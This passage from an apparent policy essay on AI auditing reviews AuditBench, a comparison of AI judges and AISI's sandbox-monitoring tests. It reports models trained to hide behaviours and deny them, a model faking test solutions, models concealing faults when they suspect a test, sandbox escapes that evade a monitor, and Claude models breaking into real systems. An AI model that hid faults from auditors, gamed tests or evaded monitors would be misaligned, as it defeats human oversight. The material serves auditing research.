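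A model's awareness that it is being tested may also distort the measured link between small and severe misbehaviour. An unguarded chance to switch off a monitoring system looks more like a test than a request to tidy a spreadsheet does. A model could therefore misbehave in small ways during an audit but hide its severe faults, and researchers would underestimate the link. Auditors who look for severe failures need to be good at making tests realistic, and looking for small deviations may give them little practice at this.

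Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model suspected a simulation. That seems right, since Mythos 5 also used a suspected simulation as an excuse when its targets were real. Good behaviour in a test deserves more caution.

### One auditor, fourteen hidden behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far on whether an AI auditor that finds one kind of fault also finds others. The researchers trained each of 14 hidden behaviours into Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, which gave them 56 models to audit. Some of the behaviours are mild, such as flattering the user or becoming much more cheerful as a conversation goes on. Others would worry a regulator more, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or leaving loopholes when writing the rules for rewarding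 other AI systems. All the models also had training that made them less likely to confess.

The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most versions of the test it also had one extra tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the investigation counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

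The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with chat alone. The other version also had extra tools, including reports from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditor, which had already held many long conversations with each model. The table compares the two versions.

| Hidden behaviour | Found with chat alone | Found with Petri's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds information from users who might harm animals | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64 |
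| Agrees with users even when they are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 |
| All 14 behaviours | 35.5% | 30.9% |

A regulator that tested both versions of the agent on the first behaviour would choose the one without Petri, while a regulator that tested them on the second would choose the one with it. Petri was better at exposing a model's agreement with users who were wrong, which the agent found only inconsistently when it asked single questions. But Petri's standard instructions mostly concern opportunities for serious sabotage, so it missed much else. The agent also relied too heavily on Petri. When it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often, and in half of those investigations it used its questions to pursue ideas from Petri.

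The agent's success also depended heavily on how the models were trained. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on 40,000 invented documents describing a behaviour and others on 3,000 example conversations demonstrating it. They then taught the models not to confess, using either a milder method or a tougher one that also penalised confessions. Averaged across the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned from documents and received the milder training, but only 22.2% of the time on models that had learned the same 14 behaviours from conversations and received the tougher training.

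The most successful tools used a second AI model to write many varied prompts at once. The best three raised the overall success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Most of the gain came from models trained on documents, on which the best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time. On the hardest group of models, 9 of 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that examine a model's internal workings followed the same pattern, on average raising success from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easiest group and lowering it by 3.8 points in the hardest.

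An auditor's advantage on easy cases can disappear on hard ones, even when the faults are of the same kind. A regulator would see a similar problem if small deviations were mostly easy to find and severe failures mostly well hidden. However, Sheshadri and colleagues did not sort the behaviours in AuditBench by how much harm they could do, so the hard cases are not necessarily the severe ones. Their results show that detection varies between kinds of fault, but not how closely skill at finding mild faults matches skill at finding severe ones.

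They also found that a tool could uncover good evidence without helping the agent succeed. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. A tool that reads the model's internal signals pointed to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for that specific trick. In another case, Petri's summaries plainly described a model's growing enthusiasm, but the agent mistook it for flattery. A human firm might similarly collect the right documents and fail to see what they mean, particularly if its staff have only dealt with smaller problems.

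### A specialist that helped only sometimes

An independent experiment on some of the AuditBench models tested whether an auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet did better with a small specialist AI judge that scored replies for signs of misalignment. The judge was trained on 413 examples from four of the 14 behaviours. The agent's success rate rose from 48% to 60% in an early run, but that could have been due to chance, and there was no overall gain in a larger run with 25 investigations per behaviour.

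The judge clearly helped the agent find only one behaviour, the loopholes in rules for rewarding AI systems, which the agent had struggled to find alone. It clearly made the agent worse at finding the secret preference for Russia, which the agent was already good at finding. Both were among the behaviours the judge had learned from. The judge made no clear difference to two behaviours that were new to it.

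Familiarity with a fault was therefore not enough to make the judge useful. The agent mostly used the judge to check a suspicion it already had, and in the Russian case the judge seems to have led the agent away from the correct suspicion. An auditing firm that trained its staff on a library of past deviations might likewise find that they improved somewhat at spotting similar faults but little at spotting others. The experiment is too small to support further conclusions, since 25 investigations per behaviour can miss even a fairly large effect.

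### When the ranking of two auditors reverses

Shin (2026), in *Exposure is not manifestation*, compared two auditors on the same 720 replies from AI models. One was a small model that Shin had built to check behaviour, with 146 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The other was a frontier model, one of the most capable available, with no special training for the task.

Half the replies came from models given instructions meant to produce a bad behaviour, such as flattering the user, encouraging emotional dependence or inventing memories. The rest came from matching conversations without those instructions. Shin had the auditors judge both exposure (whether the model had received the bad instruction) and manifestation (whether the behaviour appeared in the reply). The behaviour appeared in only 61% of the replies written under a bad instruction.

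Shin measured success with AUROC, the chance that an auditor rates a randomly chosen reply with the target as more suspicious than one without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect auditor gets 1. In the original comparison, the small auditor gave each reply a graded score, while the frontier model could only answer yes or no. He then repeated the comparison with both auditors answering in the same way.

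| How the auditors answered | Exposure: small auditor | Exposure: frontier model | Manifestation: small auditor | Manifestation: frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small auditor by score, frontier model by yes or no | 0.804 | 0.718 | 0.690 | 0.811 |
| Both by score | 0.804 | 0.834 | 0.690 | 0.958 |
| Both by yes or no | 0.736 | 0.718 | 0.660 | 0.811 |

In the first row, the small auditor does better on exposure and worse on manifestation, so a regulator's choice would depend entirely on the target. The reversal is weaker in the other rows. When both auditors answered in the same way, they were too close to separate on exposure, and the frontier model was clearly better on manifestation. The small auditor's apparent advantage therefore came partly from the answer format. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) makes the related point that a fair comparison of AI judges has to match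 their thresholds rather than rely on whatever settings they happen to use.

In every row, switching the target from exposure to manifestation still moved the gap between the two auditors by about 0.2 in the frontier model's favour. Something similar could happen in an audit of a developer. One auditor might be good at noticing that staff had switched off a monitoring system, while another was better at working out whether a model had done anything dangerous while it was off. The first auditor would find more deviations, but the second might be more likely to find the severe failure.

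The two auditors also made different mistakes. The frontier model's yes-or-no answers missed 64 of the 225 replies that contained the behaviour, and the small auditor caught 37 of those 64. If a regulator had investigated every reply that either auditor flagged, it would have found 198 cases instead of the 161 found by the frontier model alone, but false alarms would have risen from 2 to about 125. This supports choosing a second auditor with different methods, provided someone has time to check the extra alarms.

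A serious weakness of the manifestation results is that no human checked whether the behaviour had appeared, and the answer key came from another frontier AI judge. Part of the frontier model's lead may be agreement between two similar models, as Shin acknowledges. The small auditor had also learned from material closer to the exposure target. All three behaviours are fairly minor to a regulator worried about catastrophe, so the study compares two kinds of ordinary fault.

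AISI's tests of a monitoring program suggest that larger faults are sometimes easier to detect than smaller ones. AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits their actions, while the monitor watched what they did but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models (凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings). These figures exclude the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, so a regulator that tested it only on those would have thought it excellent.

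### Why a link between faults is not a link between skills

Small and severe faults can go together perfectly while the skills needed to find them do not. Suppose 10 of 100 models write insecure code, and exactly the same ten would sabotage their monitoring if they had the chance. Two invented auditors examine all 100 models:

| | Auditor A | Auditor B |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Scans code for security holes | Stages realistic chances for sabotage |
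| Models with insecure code found | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Models that would sabotage found | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

A regulator that graded the auditors on insecure code would choose auditor A, which has no way to detect sabotage. If the regulator knew about the link between insecure code and sabotage, it could still use auditor A's findings as a warning and order sabotage tests on the ten models, but it would need auditor B to run them.

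Conversely, even if insecure code and sabotage were unrelated, an auditor that carefully read every record of a model's work could be good at finding both, because its method would cover both. Emergent misalignment can therefore help a regulator decide which models deserve a closer look, but the regulator needs studies more like AuditBench to judge auditors.

The two skills could still overlap somewhat if an auditor knows that small deviations can be linked to serious failures. For example, an auditor that finds insecure code and knows it can accompany wider misbehaviour may investigate further and discover sabotage too. A regulator could encourage this by giving credit for the further investigation as well as the original finding.

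### From automated auditors to auditing firms

None of these studies measured a correlation across independent auditors. AuditBench compared 13 versions of essentially one auditor, because the same AI model ran every investigation and only its tools changed. Sixteen attempts by that model reduce the effect of luck, but they are not evidence about 16 different firms. Shin compared only two auditors, too few to show whether skill at one task usually accompanies skill at another.

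The tests were also easier than real audits in some ways. Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so the agent never had to decide that a model had none, and nine of its ten guesses could be wrong without penalty. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a narrow behaviour into a model may leave traces that make it easier to find than one that developed gradually. The tests were harder in other ways, because the agent could not interview staff or compare test records with computing bills. The main results also come from only one kind of base model.

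An AI agent in a benchmark has no paying client to upset by reporting a fault, so these studies provide evidence about the detection rate but not the reporting rate. The little evidence on human teams comes from different tests. In an earlier auditing game, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective, whereas the one team in the sandbagging game did no better than chance. Both the teams and the faults differed, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the gap.

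Benchmarks also leave out the problem of deciding where to look, which Anthropic faced when searching for its own incidents. In July 2026, it reported three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems. It had searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. That search missed a set of records that also involved internet access, and Anthropic found a fourth case in August while gathering material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million records, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged. The wider scan found the same four cases and no others as severe (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)).

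Finding all four known cases is encouraging, but a method that catches four out of four could still miss up to 53% of similar cases (the 95% upper bound from the exact version of the rule of three). All four cases also happened in tests built by the same outside partner and involved the same kind of mistaken internet connection, so a scan that recognises them reliably might not recognise a severe failure of another type. The first search failed because it left out some of the relevant records, and an auditor can make that mistake however well it recognises a break-in.

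Automated auditors are easier to study than auditing firms, because a regulator can run the same agent thousands of times on mild and severe planted faults, at modest cost and without the agent remembering earlier tests. If firms come to rely on such agents, the regulator could learn much about the agents directly. It would still have to test the firms, because their staff decide which systems to examine, whether to believe an alarm and what to report.
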